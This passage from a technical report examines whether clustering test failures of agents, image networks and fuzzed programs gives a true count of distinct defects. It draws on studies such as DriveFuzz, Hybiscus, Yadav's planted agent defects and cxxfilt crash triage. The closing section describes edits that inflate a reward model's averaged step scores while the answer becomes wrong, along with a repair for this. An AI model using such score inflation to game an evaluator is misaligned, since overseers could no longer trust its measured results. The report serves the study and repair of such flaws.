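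After watching recordings, the researchers placed the dominant patterns in two categories, unsafe sideways manoeuvres and inadequate responses to traffic ahead. The same failures can therefore be counted as 200, 12 or 2, depending on how much detail the count should preserve. The researchers had tuned the clustering to match about 100 scenarios already sorted into seven groups. Such tuning can make the groups agree with people's judgement of similarity, but it does not show that the failures in a group share a single cause.

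### One set of collisions, several counts

Suppose the delivery robot has eight new collisions. In each run, it kept a constant distance from the kerb: 0.5, 0.8, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5, 2.8, 3.5 or 3.8 metres. The log records this distance once a second. The runs at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 metres lasted four seconds, and the other four lasted 12.

The tester first compares only the last four seconds. The distance between two runs is the root-mean-square gap between their paths, which here is the difference in their distances from the kerb. Dividing the collisions into two groups of four gives a = 0.87 and b = 2.65 for the run at 0.5 metres, so its silhouette score is 0.67.

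The average score is 0.59 for two groups, at most 0.55 for three, 0.67 for four and below 0.67 for five or more. Choosing the highest score gives four groups. Under the 20 percent rule, the tester reports two groups, because any number above two would need a score of at least 0.70.

Here, DBSCAN starts a group whenever two failures are within ε of each other. If ε is 0.5 metres, it finds four pairs. If ε is 0.8 metres, it finds one group, because neighbouring failures are at most 0.7 metres apart and form a chain from the first to the last. If ε is 0.2 metres, all eight failures are outliers.

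Now suppose the tester compares whole runs and pads the short ones with zeros. A zero means the robot was at the kerb, so the padding adds eight seconds of driving that never happened. The runs at 3.5 and 3.8 metres are now 3.11 metres apart instead of 0.3. The short runs at 0.5 and 1.5 metres are only 0.58 metres apart, because they share eight seconds of zeros. With ε at 0.5 metres, every run is an outlier. Repeating each short run's last position instead of adding zeros would restore the four pairs.

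| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| K-means, highest silhouette score | 4 groups |
| K-means, 20 percent rule | 2 groups |
| DBSCAN, ε = 0.2 m | 8 outliers |
| DBSCAN, ε = 0.5 m | 4 groups |
| DBSCAN, ε = 0.8 m | 1 group |
| DBSCAN, ε = 0.5 m, whole runs padded with zeros | 8 outliers |

A tester who counts each outlier as a unique failure could report one, two, four or eight kinds of failure from the same log. The tester can't tell from any of these numbers how many defects the robot has, because the paths do not show why it collided. It may have braked late in all eight runs, or missed an obstacle on its left in some of them.

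### One defect in several groups, several defects in one

A single defect can produce trajectories with different shapes. *DriveFuzz* (2022), a search for failures in driving software, traced its results to 34 bugs by replaying the recorded runs. One bug caused a collision in some scenarios and made the car leave its lane in others, depending on the location and the nearby objects. Grouping by outcome would count this bug twice, and grouping by trajectory could split it into even more groups.

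Even a single run can be counted as two failures. Almanee and colleagues describe a car that did not anticipate a truck crossing a junction from the left. The car braked sharply, stopped in the middle of the junction and was hit by the truck a second later. The detector handles each type of violation separately, so it records both a hard-braking violation and a collision. The researchers attribute both to the planning software's inability to react to a sudden change in the truck's behaviour.

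The position data in Indago's driving task have a similar weakness, because a car's path largely follows the track. As examples of two failure modes, Biagiola and Tonella describe one car that fails on the last curve of its track and another whose track has a difficult left curve near the start. These could be separate defects, or the agent could take sharp curves badly wherever they occur. In Parking, the trajectory also depends on where the car starts and which space it must reach.

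The opposite error is to group different defects together because their trajectories are similar. A car that does not detect an obstacle and a car that detects it but brakes too weakly could follow the same path into it. A record of the car's positions does not include what its software detected, so no choice of k or ε can reliably separate the two. If the tester keeps only one failure from the group, evidence of the other defect may disappear, as the left-side collisions did from the delivery robot's archive. More detailed records may help, but Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, note that small errors in one module of the driving software can surface later in another. This makes it hard to link a failure of the whole system to a particular module's output.

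Outcome labels have both problems. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) reports that 169 of 1,000 DriveFuzz runs failed. These failures had 259 labels: 150 for running red lights, 76 for leaving the lane, 23 for collisions and 10 for getting stuck. Many runs therefore had more than one label, while runs with the same label could have failed through different mechanisms. A manual audit also found 13 runs whose labels differed from DriveFuzz's records and marked 19 as uncertain, so the researchers assessed the mechanism separately from the labels.

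Overcounting and undercounting can also cancel out. If one defect is split across three groups and three other defects share a fourth group, the count of four defects is correct, but most of the groups would mislead a developer. Checking whether failures are grouped correctly requires failures whose causes are already known.

### The case for grouping by behaviour

*The Pursuit of Diversity* argues that trajectory clustering captures meaningful differences in behaviour rather than "superficial input variations". Indago's driving results support this. The genetic algorithm's failures looked highly varied when judged by their inputs, but the trajectories showed that most of them belonged together. Clustering trajectories does not remove every effect of the input, since the trajectory still reflects the shape of the track, but it can expose repetition that comparing inputs would miss.

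Grouping also saves time. Almanee and colleagues needed one and a half to two minutes to check a scenario by replaying it, so replaying the 342 violations their detector removed would take about 9 to 11 hours. A developer with 200 failures can start with one example from each of 12 patterns and look for an explanation that might cover the rest. Even if some patterns share a defect, this is a better starting point than 12 failures from the same block.

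Grouping failures can be useful even if the number of groups does not show how many failure modes the agent has. *DISEIL* (2026), a method for choosing which demonstrations a robot should learn from, sorts failed runs into three groups by geometry alone. In a task where a robot arm must push a block to a target, one group contains runs in which the block reached the goal area but was almost upside down. In another, the arm never made effective contact with the block. These descriptions help to decide what to demonstrate next, but the paper states that three is not the number of failure modes.

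Testers can reduce the risks by inspecting several failures from each group, including some far from its centre, and by treating outliers as possible rare defects. They can also compare the groups with successful runs. *PEARL* discards a failure pattern if its centre falls within a group of successful behaviour, because a pattern that also occurs in successful runs may not be the cause of the failures.

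## Checking failure groups against known defects

Researchers need failures with known causes to check whether failure groups match defects. They can plant defects or trace real failures by hand, then compare the groups with the known causes. Most of this work is on neural networks that process images and some is on conventional software, while agents have received less attention.

### Purity, completeness and splitting

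The purity of a group is the share of its failures that have the group's most common cause:

purity = failures with the most common cause ÷ all failures in the group

Completeness is the share of known causes that have a group of their own. Measuring it requires a rule for how pure a group must be, and the table below uses a minimum of 90 percent. The table shows five ways to group the delivery robot's 12 original failures, ten of which come from late braking and two from the left-side defect.

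| Grouping | Groups | Average purity | Completeness | Groups per defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 together | 1 | 83% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 9 late; 1 late with 2 left | 2 | 83% | 50% | 1 |
| 10 late; 2 left | 2 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 5 late; 5 late; 2 left | 3 | 100% | 100% | 1.5 |
| Every failure alone | 12 | 100% | 100% | 6 |

The second grouping has the right number of groups, but a developer who inspects one failure from the mixed group may never see the left-side defect. The last grouping has perfect purity and completeness, but a tester who used it would report 12 defects. Neither measure falls when one defect is split across many groups, so a check should also report the number of groups per defect.

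### Images with a planted cause

In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024) planted causes of failure in images for six automotive neural networks, including ones that detect the direction of a driver's gaze, find children alone on the back seat and predict the steering angle. They took images that a network handled correctly and altered them in one of nine ways, such as drawing a mask over the driver's mouth, blurring the picture or placing an unfamiliar object on the back seat. If the network failed on the altered image, the alteration was the root cause. Not every alteration suited every network, so there were 29 combinations of network and cause.

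The researchers mixed these failures with others from the original test images and compared 99 grouping procedures. Each procedure combined a method for representing images as numbers, an optional dimension-reduction step and a clustering algorithm. A cause counted as found if it accounted for at least 90 percent of the images in some group. Attaoui and colleagues call the share of causes found "coverage", but it corresponds to completeness in this report and is unrelated to filled cells.

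Their recommended procedure describes each image with VGG-16, a network pretrained on a large general collection of photographs. It then compresses these descriptions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar items close together, and groups them with DBSCAN. The groups had an average purity of 94.3 percent, and 28 of the 29 causes had at least one group. But there were 174 groups, about six for each cause found. For the network that estimates the position of the driver's head, the procedure made 77 groups for eight causes.

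The table compares it with four others. Xception and ResNet-50 are also image networks with general training.

| Image description | Reduction | Clustering | Groups | Causes found (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | K-means | 19 | 17 |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | K-means | 24 | 20 |
| Xception | UMAP | DBSCAN | 97 | 25 |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 174 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 | None | HDBSCAN | 284 | 24 |

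The procedure with 24 groups came closest to the true number of causes, but it missed nine of them, so choosing a procedure by the accuracy of its count would have meant overlooking almost a third of the causes. Attaoui and colleagues accept extra groups because people can look through them quickly. In an earlier study, they found that five images from a group were enough to recognise the cause. Accepting extra groups is sensible for a safety engineer who wants to miss nothing, but the number of groups then can't be used as a count of causes.

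In a second experiment, the researchers varied how many images each cause contributed and found that rare causes were harder to find. The recommended procedure found every cause that accounted for more than 18 percent of a set's failures, but only 85 percent of the rarer ones. One K-means procedure found 77 percent of the common causes and 34 percent of the rare ones. No procedure did well at finding causes that accounted for less than 5 percent of the failures. The delivery robot's left-side defect caused two of 12 failures, so it would be among the rarer causes.

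How the images were described also mattered. Some procedures used heatmaps, which record how strongly each part of a network influenced its answer. These could separate two blurred images if one had a shadow on the mouth and the other had a shadow on the eyes, even though blur caused both failures. Purity also fell when the researchers further trained the network that described the images on ordinary images from the same task. They suggest that the network lost features that would have revealed the alterations. A description of agent behaviour learned from ordinary runs could likewise miss features that would reveal unusual failures.

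For three networks, Attaoui and colleagues also grouped failures they had not planted. They inferred the likely causes from the image simulator's settings, such as a gaze direction close to the border between two categories. The recommended procedure's groups had an average purity of 87 percent, and every presumed cause was the most common one in at least one group. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because the causes were only presumed and a cause counted as found if it was the most common one in any group.

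Even the planted causes are conditions in the images, not defects in the networks. A mask and a hand over the face count as two causes, but a network might fail on both because it relies too heavily on the mouth, and training it on partly hidden faces might then fix both. The experiment shows that clustering can recover visible differences between images, but the number of separate flaws in each network remains unknown.

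### Turning groups into a count of faults

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, used clustering to estimate how many distinct faults a network has. The steps are:

1. Run the network on its training and test images, and collect those it classifies wrongly.
2. Describe each image by 512 features from VGG-16, plus its correct class and the class the network chose.
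3. Compress the descriptions with UMAP and group them with HDBSCAN.
4. Choose the settings that give the best-separated groups, and inspect the results.
5. Discard images that belong to no group, and count each remaining group as one fault.

One of their networks recognised objects in Cifar-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It misclassified 2,880 images, which the procedure reduced to 187 "faults". This report calls them groups of similar errors, each of which may or may not correspond to one defect.

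Aghababaeyan and colleagues did not know the true defects, so they checked the groups by retraining. They took the ten largest groups for each of two Cifar-10 networks. For each group, they retrained the network on its original training images plus 85 percent of the group, then tested it on the remaining 15 percent, all of which it had misclassified before retraining. They repeated this five times with different random splits.

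| Network | Correct on the rest of the group | Correct on other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 29.80% |

Retraining on part of a group helped much more with the rest of that group than with other groups, so the groups are evidently not arbitrary. But this result would be likely even if the failures in a group had several causes. The images in a group look alike, and the procedure also groups them by correct class and by the network's wrong answer, so the added training images closely resemble the test images.

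The improvement on other groups is harder to interpret. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that repairing one fault may partly repair related ones. Alternatively, retraining with any added images might have changed some borderline answers. Retraining on randomly chosen misclassified images would help distinguish these explanations.

The check is also poor at detecting overcounting. Suppose the clustering had split one defect into two groups, so that retraining on the first also corrected 67 percent of the second. This would raise the average correction rate across the 12-layer network's 186 other groups by only about 0.2 percentage points. A table of results for each pair of groups would reveal the split. The check covered only the largest groups, and smaller ones may be less reliable.

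Researchers still use the estimate. In May 2026, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, relied on it to evaluate a method for choosing which images people should label when they can afford to label only a few. They used the original code and settings, which gave totals of 319, 690 and 5,801 faults for three networks. The largest total was for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Their score is:

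fault detection rate = groups with at least one selected image ÷ the smaller of the number of images selected and the total number of groups

With 500 ImageNet images, CAFD scored 0.81 and the best rival scored 0.76, or about 405 and 380 groups. If the clustering split some defects across several groups, some of CAFD's roughly 25 extra groups could be repeats. The retraining check does not show whether this happened, because it covered 20 groups from networks with ten classes.

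Abbasishahkoo and colleagues acknowledge that their fault counts may contain approximation errors, and they chose an established method to keep their results consistent with earlier work. Sharing a method makes studies easier to compare, but any bias in the clustering affects all of them.

### From single images to long runs

*DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) describes its estimate as tailored to image datasets. An image network gives one answer to one image, so the tester knows which input to describe. With an agent, the tester has to choose which part of a long run to describe without knowing where the decisive mistake is.

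An agent's failure is also harder to describe than an image classifier's. VGG-16 provides general features for almost any photograph, but nothing equally general exists for a robot's movements or a language model's tool calls. The image procedure also records the correct class alongside the network's wrong answer, but a long task often has many acceptable actions at each step, so the tester cannot record a single correct one.

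The retraining check is also harder to interpret for agents. The researchers could show a retrained image network the same image again, but a retrained driving policy may steer differently from the start and never reach the junction where it used to crash. If so, the absence of a crash would not show whether the policy had learned to handle the junction. Attaoui and colleagues likewise tested networks in isolation and left testing whole systems to future work.

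Researchers can apply the same experimental design to agents by planting known causes of failure, grouping the resulting failures, and measuring purity, completeness and splitting. But a purity of 94 percent on blurred and masked images gives no reason to expect similar purity on collisions or failed office tasks.

### Programs with several known faults

In conventional software, a fault is an identifiable piece of code, so researchers can establish the correct grouping more firmly. An, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Test Distance for Failure Clustering with Hypergraph Modelling*, used real faults in Java programs and planted faults in C programs. They built versions containing up to seven faults and recorded which fault caused each test failure.

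A small example from their paper shows why similar runs can have different causes. A program has six parts, and parts 3 and 4 are faulty.

| Test | Parts it runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | Pass |
| 3 | 2, 3, 5 | Fails because of part 3 |
| 4 | 1, 4 | Fails because of part 4 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 5 | Fails because of part 4 |

Tests 4 and 5 fail for the same reason, but tests 3 and 5 run more of the same parts. If distance is the share of parts that two tests do not have in common, tests 3 and 5 are 0.50 apart and tests 4 and 5 are 0.75 apart, so a clustering algorithm would wrongly join tests 3 and 5.

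Hybiscus, the method of An and colleagues, gives a part less weight if many tests run it. The passing tests also run parts 2 and 5, so sharing them is weak evidence about why a test failed. Only tests 4 and 5 run part 4. Including the passing tests in the weighting corrects the grouping, because the distance between tests 4 and 5 falls to 0.45, while the distance between tests 3 and 5 becomes 0.58.

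In 418 of 605 test runs, Hybiscus found the right number of groups and put every failure in the right one. The table compares it with simple overlap and with MSeer, an earlier method that ranks the parts of a program by how likely they are to contain a fault.

| Method | Groups per fault, Java | Perfect, Java | Groups per fault, C | Perfect, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybiscus | 1.21 | 68% | 0.94 | 73% |
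| Simple overlap | 1.02 | 67% | 0.86 | 59% |
| MSeer | 1.67 | 41% | 3.19 | 25% |

Simple overlap averaged almost exactly one group per fault on the Java programs, yet it grouped the failures wrongly in a third of those programs. Too many groups in some programs offset too few in others. Across the study's methods, the average ranged from 0.76 to 3.19 groups per fault, even though all methods for a given language were tested on the same programs and faults.

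Hybiscus starts with every failure in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups, and a large part of the difficulty was choosing when to stop. The grouping was perfect at some point in this process for 95 percent of the Java programs and 87 percent of the C programs, but the automatic stopping rule chose a perfect grouping for only 68 and 73 percent. The task was sometimes easy, since about a third of the Java programs had only two failing tests, which can only be grouped together or kept apart.

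An and colleagues also report "completeness", but they use the term to mean the absence of splitting, where all failures with the same cause stay in one group. Their figures are therefore not comparable with the image study's completeness figures.

They also excluded failures that could not be assigned to a single fault. In some C programs, a test passed with either of two faults alone but failed when both were active. Such a failure belongs to both groups, so an algorithm that places each failure in only one group misrepresents it. Suppose the delivery robot detects obstacles half a second late and also brakes half a second late. If it can stop in time despite either delay but not both, repairing either defect would prevent the collision. Because the study excluded such failures, it does not measure how much interacting faults make the groups less distinct, and the logs of a real agent may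 contain many of them. An and colleagues suggest allowing groups to overlap in future work.

When nobody has planted the faults, investigators can try to identify them afterwards. *DriveFuzz* did this for its 34 bugs by replaying failed drives. The diagnosis depends on the investigators' judgement, especially for a trained policy, where they cannot point to faulty code. Software testers can also check crash counts against the bug fixes that stop the crashes.

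### Seven defects planted in a customer-service agent

In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) planted defects in a language-model agent to see whether a varied set of tests would detect them. The agent handled airline tasks in the τ²-bench benchmark, talking to a simulated customer and using tools to change bookings. A second language model extracted 30 requirements from the airline's policy and wrote three scenarios for each: an ordinary case, an edge case and a case with a difficult but well-meaning customer. The 90 scenarios filled a 30 by 3 archive, one per cell, so coverage was 100 percent.

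Yadav then introduced seven defects into the agent's instructions or tools, one at a time. The unaltered agent passed 88 percent of the generated scenarios. A defect counted as detected if the pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

| Planted defect | Most it could lower the pass rate | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 24-hour cancellation rule | 0 points | 4 points |
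| Reverse one policy condition | 2 points | 0 points |
| Remove the cancellation tool | 9 points | 8 points |
| Rename a setting of one tool | Not established | 10 points |
| Always transfer the customer to a human | 10 points | 14 points |
| Keep only the first 40% of the policy | 49 points | 2 points |
| Keep only the last four turns of the conversation | Not established | −4 points |

The overall pass rate on the generated scenarios detected one of the seven defects, the forced transfers. The benchmark's 50 hand-written tasks detected none. Random selections of 50 generated scenarios also detected none when Yadav required a majority of the selections to detect a defect. The single detection depended on the threshold. At 15 points, the generated scenarios would have detected nothing, and at 5 points they would also have detected the renamed setting.

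The middle column gives what Yadav calls the ceiling. Let N be the number of scenarios and b the number that both involve the changed element and pass before the change. A defect can turn at most these b passes into failures, so:

largest fall the defect can cause = b ÷ N

Twelve of the 90 scenarios named the cancellation tool in their grading, and the agent originally passed eight of them. Removing the tool could therefore lower the pass rate by at most 9 points (8 ÷ 90), which is below the threshold. All eight scenarios failed after the tool was removed, but the defect still went undetected. Yadav could identify the affected scenarios for five defects, and four of those defects could each lower the pass rate by at most 10 points.

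The actual fall in the pass rate can exceed the formula's ceiling if other results change by chance or if the defect affects scenarios that the tester did not identify. A high ceiling doesn't guarantee detection. Cutting the policy to its first 40 percent had a ceiling of 49 points but lowered the pass rate by only 2.

On the hand-written tasks, the pass rate rose when the cancellation tool was removed. Seven of the 50 tasks involved cancellation, and the agent failed all three of those it had previously passed. But passes among the other 43 tasks rose from 22 to 27, so the total rose from 25 to 27. In the benchmark's retail section, removing the tool for exchanging goods made the agent fail all six tasks that needed the tool and had previously passed, yet the total rose from 20 to 21 of 48.

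Some of this was chance, because each task ran only once per version of the agent. Yadav later ran the seven cancellation tasks three more times with each version. Without the tool, the agent failed all 21 attempts. With it, the agent passed only three, all on the same task, so two of the three original passes did not recur. The missing tool was a real defect, but it lowered the pass rate on these tasks by an estimated 14 percentage points, rather than the 43 first estimated.

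Yadav recommends examining the affected cells separately instead of averaging over the archive. On the 12 generated scenarios that involved the cancellation tool, the pass rate fell by 67 points, which is easy to detect. The reversed policy condition, however, caused no detectable fall even among the scenarios it affected. Deleting the cancellation rule improved the agent's results on the 13 relevant hand-written tasks by 31 points, because the agent had applied the rule too strictly. A planted change may not cause failures, so researchers need to confirm its effect before they expect a search to find it.

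### Why forced transfers had no cell

The forced transfers revealed a different weakness of the archive, whose axes did not record what the agent did. They recorded only the policy requirement and the kind of scenario. In the hand-written airline tasks, the share of conversations with a transfer to a human rose from 36 to 84 percent, but only nine of the 90 scenarios mentioned transfers. The pass rate on those nine fell by 11 points, which was too uncertain to count as a detection. Many of the other failures were spread across cells with unrelated labels.

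In the retail section, none of the scenarios or hand-written tasks that Yadav ran mentioned transfers. The ceiling was therefore zero, but the defect still showed up as a 17-point drop in the pass rate on the hand-written tasks. Someone who examined only the labelled cells would have missed it.

The size of the measured fall also depended on the grading method. Some checks compared the final state of the bookings with the correct state, so an agent that only transferred the customer would pass if the right decision was to change nothing. On the generated airline scenarios, these checks gave a fall of only 7 points, while grading by a language model that read the conversations gave a fall of 22 points.

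Yadav suggests adding a descriptor calculated from the agent's behaviour, such as whether it transferred the customer or which tools it called. This would give forced transfers their own cell, but Yadav did not test it. The descriptor would also need scenarios where the original agent does not transfer the customer, since otherwise the defect would change nothing.

There is slight evidence that varied scenarios helped. None of the seven defects was detected with 30 ordinary cases. Yadav also drew 30 scenarios at random from all three kinds, 20 times, and the forced transfers were detectable in five of the 20 draws. The other six defects were detected once in 120 trials. The random draws also changed which requirements the tests covered, so the kind of scenario may not explain the whole difference.

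The study is small. It used one model as the agent, the customer and the judge, so all three roles may share blind spots. Each kind of defect appeared once in the airline experiment, and only two kinds had a second version in retail. After seeing the main results, Yadav defined the separate scoring of affected cells, ran the retail experiment and compared the kinds of scenario.

The most important limit for defect counting is that each version of the agent had only one planted defect. The experiment tests whether an archive's results reveal a defect, but not whether they separate two defects that are present together. An archive could reveal each defect on its own and still put failures from both defects in one cell.

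### Planting defects in trained policies

For trained policies, muPRL could supply realistic defects. It introduces errors modelled on mistakes that developers have made in reinforcement-learning programs. Nobody appears to have used it yet to score a failure archive by planting several defects and checking how many the archive separates.

A tester could do this by training one policy with both defects and two others with one defect each. A search would find failures of the first policy, and the tester would rerun each failing test case on the other two. For the delivery robot, the results would give these labels:

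| Fails with late braking alone | Fails with the left-side defect alone | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Late braking |
| No | Yes | Left-side defect |
| Yes | Yes | Either defect is enough |
| No | No | Both together, or another cause |

The tester could then separately calculate purity, completeness and the number of groups per defect for the full log and for the elites. A defect that appears in the log but not among the elites would be one the archive had discarded.

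Labels linking failures to planted defects would be less certain for trained policies than for conventional software. An and colleagues could switch a planted fault in a C program on or off without altering the rest of the code, but retraining a policy can change many of its actions, including some unrelated to the planted defect. The tester would need to train several policies with each planted defect and several with none, and run each test case repeatedly. Otherwise, ordinary differences between policies could look like the effects of a defect.

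## Counting defects by the repairs that remove them

Testers can estimate how many defects an agent has, even when nobody planted any, by repairing it and checking which failures disappear together. In ordinary software, researchers used this approach to trace more than 57,000 crashes to nine bugs. Defects in trained agents are harder to count this way, because retraining changes much of an agent's behaviour at once.

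### One minimal repair

Two failures share a defect if one minimal repair stops both. A repair is minimal for a failure if it stops that failure and no smaller part of it would.

If the definition did not require the repair to be minimal, any two failures would share a defect, because switching the delivery robot off would stop all 12 of its collisions. A software update that corrected the braking and restored detection on the left would also stop all 12, but it is not minimal for any of them, because half the update would be enough for each collision. One half stops ten collisions and the other stops two, so the correct count is two defects.

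A repair can also be too narrow. If a developer makes the robot halt at the exact spot of one recorded collision, the change stops only that failure, and counting 12 such changes would give 12 defects. A repair therefore has to stop similar failures that the developer did not use to design it.

Even a general and indivisible repair may not correct a flaw. Limiting the robot to a very low speed might prevent both kinds of collision, just as a rule against passing an extended stop arm might have prevented both kinds of school-bus incident. Testers have to exclude such safeguards and accept only repairs that correct a faulty step, but two developers may disagree about which repairs do that.

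Some failures have more than one minimal repair. For example, if a robot hits an obstacle only because it both detects the obstacle late and brakes late, fixing either defect prevents the collision. That collision shares one defect with the robot's other late-detection failures and another with its other late-braking failures, although those two kinds of failure may have no defect in common. The failures then do not divide into separate groups, but the tester can still count the two repairs.

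### From 57,142 crashes to nine bugs

Klees, Ruef and colleagues used this definition in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) to check how fuzzers count bugs. They ran two fuzzers, AFL and a modified version called AFLFast, on an old release of cxxfilt, a small program that makes encoded function names readable. Repeated 24-hour runs produced 57,142 inputs that crashed cxxfilt.

Developers had kept fixing cxxfilt for years after that release. Klees and colleagues built 812 versions of the program, one for each later change to its source code, and ran every crashing input on every version. If an input stopped causing a crash after a change, they attributed the crash to the bug that the change had fixed.

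A memory error does not always crash a program, so an unrelated change can hide a bug without fixing it. The researchers therefore added tools that report many such errors even when the program keeps running. They also read each change that stopped a crash to see whether it fixed more than one bug. One change had imported a batch of fixes, which they split into five. Without the split, they would have counted five bugs instead of nine.

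| What someone counts | Result | Compared with the number of bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a "unique" execution path | About 57,000 | 6,339 times as many |
| Different call stacks | 595 | 66 times as many |
| Bug fixes | 9 | |

AFL compares crashes by their execution paths, the routes that runs take through the program's code. It counts a crash as unique if the path includes a step between two pieces of code that no earlier crash took, or omits a step that all earlier crashes took. If a faulty function always crashes and the program can reach it by two branches, AFL counts two unique crashes for one bug.

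The 6,339 figure combines all the runs, but AFL judges uniqueness separately within each run, so the same path may be counted many times. For a single run, Klees and colleagues give a figure of roughly 500 unique crashes per bug, compared with about 46 call stacks.

A call stack lists the functions that a program has started and not yet finished. Testers often compare only the most recent few, and Klees and colleagues used three. In their example, a function corrupts some text and passes it to a second function, which passes it to a third, and the program crashes there. Comparing three functions correctly identifies one bug. Comparing five also includes whatever called the faulty function, so one bug can look like several. Comparing two leaves out the faulty function, so a different bug that corrupts the same text would look identical.

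Grouping crashes by call stack produced both errors in cxxfilt. One bug produced 362 different call stacks, and about 16 percent of all call stacks came from more than one bug. Another bug caused only two of the crashes, and both had call stacks that other bugs also produced. A tester who kept one crash per call stack could have discarded both crashes, leaving no evidence of that bug.

Crash counts were also a poor guide to which fuzzer was better. AFLFast found many more unique crashes than AFL (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰), but only slightly more bugs per run (p = 0.066, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). AFLFast may have a small but real advantage in finding bugs, but the crash counts made the evidence for it look much stronger than it was.

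Most of the extra crashes were repeats. Three of the nine bugs caused 98 percent of the crashes, and every run found all three. No run found more than five of the other six. Near the end of a search, one crash from a bug the search had not yet triggered can therefore matter more than the previous thousand crashes.

The count of nine is approximate. Another 98 inputs still crashed the newest version, so at least one more bug remained, and four stopped causing crashes after changes that the researchers could not explain. They may also have missed a change that fixed two bugs at once. None of this would bring the count near 595, but the figures come from one program. Klees and colleagues cite a study by van Tonder and colleagues, which found that both methods also overcounted bugs in other programs.

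### How a unique path resembles a filled cell

A unique path and a filled cell both show that a run differed from earlier ones in some chosen feature. Both also guide the search, since AFL keeps and alters inputs that take new paths, much as MAP-Elites does with its elites. A search that rewards differences in a feature will find failures that differ in it, whether or not their causes differ. The bug with 362 call stacks is like a dead obstacle sensor that fills every cell of the robot's archive, because in each case one defect is counted many times.

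However, dividing the number of filled cells by 6,339 would not give a reliable estimate of the number of defects. AFL can count one defect many times because a program can have an enormous number of paths, whereas an archive with 100 cells can count it at most 100 times. The archive is also more likely than AFL to lose a defect, because it keeps only one elite per cell, while AFL saves every crash it considers unique.

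A path also differs from a typical descriptor because it records which code ran, so it often includes the faulty step. Descriptors such as the robot's speed and distance from the kerb cover only its outward behaviour and may not indicate what went wrong inside it.

### Recognising known bugs in firmware

The same counting errors still affected software testing when *FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, January 2026) examined fuzzers for firmware, the software built into devices such as thermostats. Hardware signals can interrupt firmware at any moment. If a signal arrives slightly later, the same bug can crash the program with a different call stack and count as a second bug.

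In another program, two separate pieces of code wrote past the end of their own storage and could damage the same nearby value. The program crashed later, always at the same place, when it used that value. A common rule that compares crash locations would count the two bugs as one, although each needs its own repair.

Duong and colleagues identify bugs without grouping crashes. For each known bug, they write a condition that describes the state of the processor and memory when the bug occurs. They then replay every input that a fuzzer saved and check which conditions it meets. Their collection has 313 conditions for 61 programs, and they used it to compare nine fuzzers. Once a bug has a condition, nobody needs to repair the program again to recognise it, but the method can't recognise bugs that nobody has described.

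Testers could write similar conditions for an agent if they can see enough of its inner workings. One condition for the delivery robot might be that its detector misses an obstacle within two metres on its left.

Duong and colleagues also found that a bug can inflate coverage. In a thermostat program with one known bug, more than 35 percent of the code that a fuzzer reached became unreachable once they fixed the bug. The bug had let the fuzzer jump into code that normal operation would not have reached. Similarly, one repair to an agent could empty many cells of its archive by making regions of behaviour unreachable, so a large fall in failure coverage does not mean that the repair removed several defects.

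### Replacing one component with correct answers

In a simulator, testers can try out a perfect repair without knowing how to build it. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) does this for driving software made of separate components. Perception detects objects, prediction estimates where they will go, localisation works out the car's position, planning chooses a path and control carries it out.

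The simulator has the true position and future motion of every object, so the researchers can replace the output of perception with the correct answers and rerun the scenario. If the car no longer breaks the rule, they attribute the violation to perception. They do the same for prediction, localisation and control.

No perfect planner exists, so the method tests planning by elimination. It replaces the outputs of the other components with correct ones, and if the violation still happens, planning is at fault. If another component is at fault, the method then searches for the last moment at which correct outputs would have prevented the violation. On a collection of real bugs and planted faults, it identified the right component every time and the right message from that component in more than 98 percent of cases.

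This gives a rough lower limit on the number of defects. If some failures stop only with correct perception and others only with correct control, the software has at least two defects. But perfect perception removes every perception defect at once, so it is far from a minimal repair. If a car misses pedestrians at night and also misjudges the length of trucks, it has two defects, but the method would assign both to perception.

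A single failure may also have several possible repairs. Wan and colleagues discuss the fatal collision between an Uber test car and a woman pushing a bicycle. The software kept changing its classification of her, and each change erased the record of her movement, so it predicted her path wrongly. Either stable classification or a predictor that kept the record might have prevented the crash. The method attributes the failure to the first component tested whose replacement prevents the violation, so the result can depend on the order of the tests.

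A policy made of one network has no separate components to replace, so its developers usually have to retrain it.

### One mechanism in ten cells

Shihab and Afrin tested how retraining affected the scoring model, or reward model, whose 44 failures filled ten cells of their archive. A reward model is not an agent, but it is simpler to retest than one because the tester can show it exactly the same text again.

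In each failure, an edited solution earned a higher score although its final answer was now wrong. Most of the failures had the same explanation. The model's overall score was the average of its scores for the individual steps, so adding high-scoring steps raised it. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and someone adds m steps with an average score of u, then:

change in the overall score = m ÷ (k + m) × (u − r)

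Adding four steps that average 0.9 to four that average 0.6 raises the overall score by 0.15, even if the new steps only repeat a wrong answer. In a control experiment, the search could choose among five other kinds of edit. Two added harmless filler, and three only changed or removed existing material. All 47 failures came from the two that added filler.

This mechanism suggests a small repair, replacing the average step score with the lowest one. Adding steps can never raise the lowest score. Shihab and Afrin repeated the search with this rule, without retraining the model, and found one failure instead of 44. By the repair test, the ten cells therefore mostly represent one defect in how the system combined its scores. The repair was less complete on a harder set of problems, where failures fell only from 41 to 19, although the largest score increase dropped from 0.232 to 0.020.

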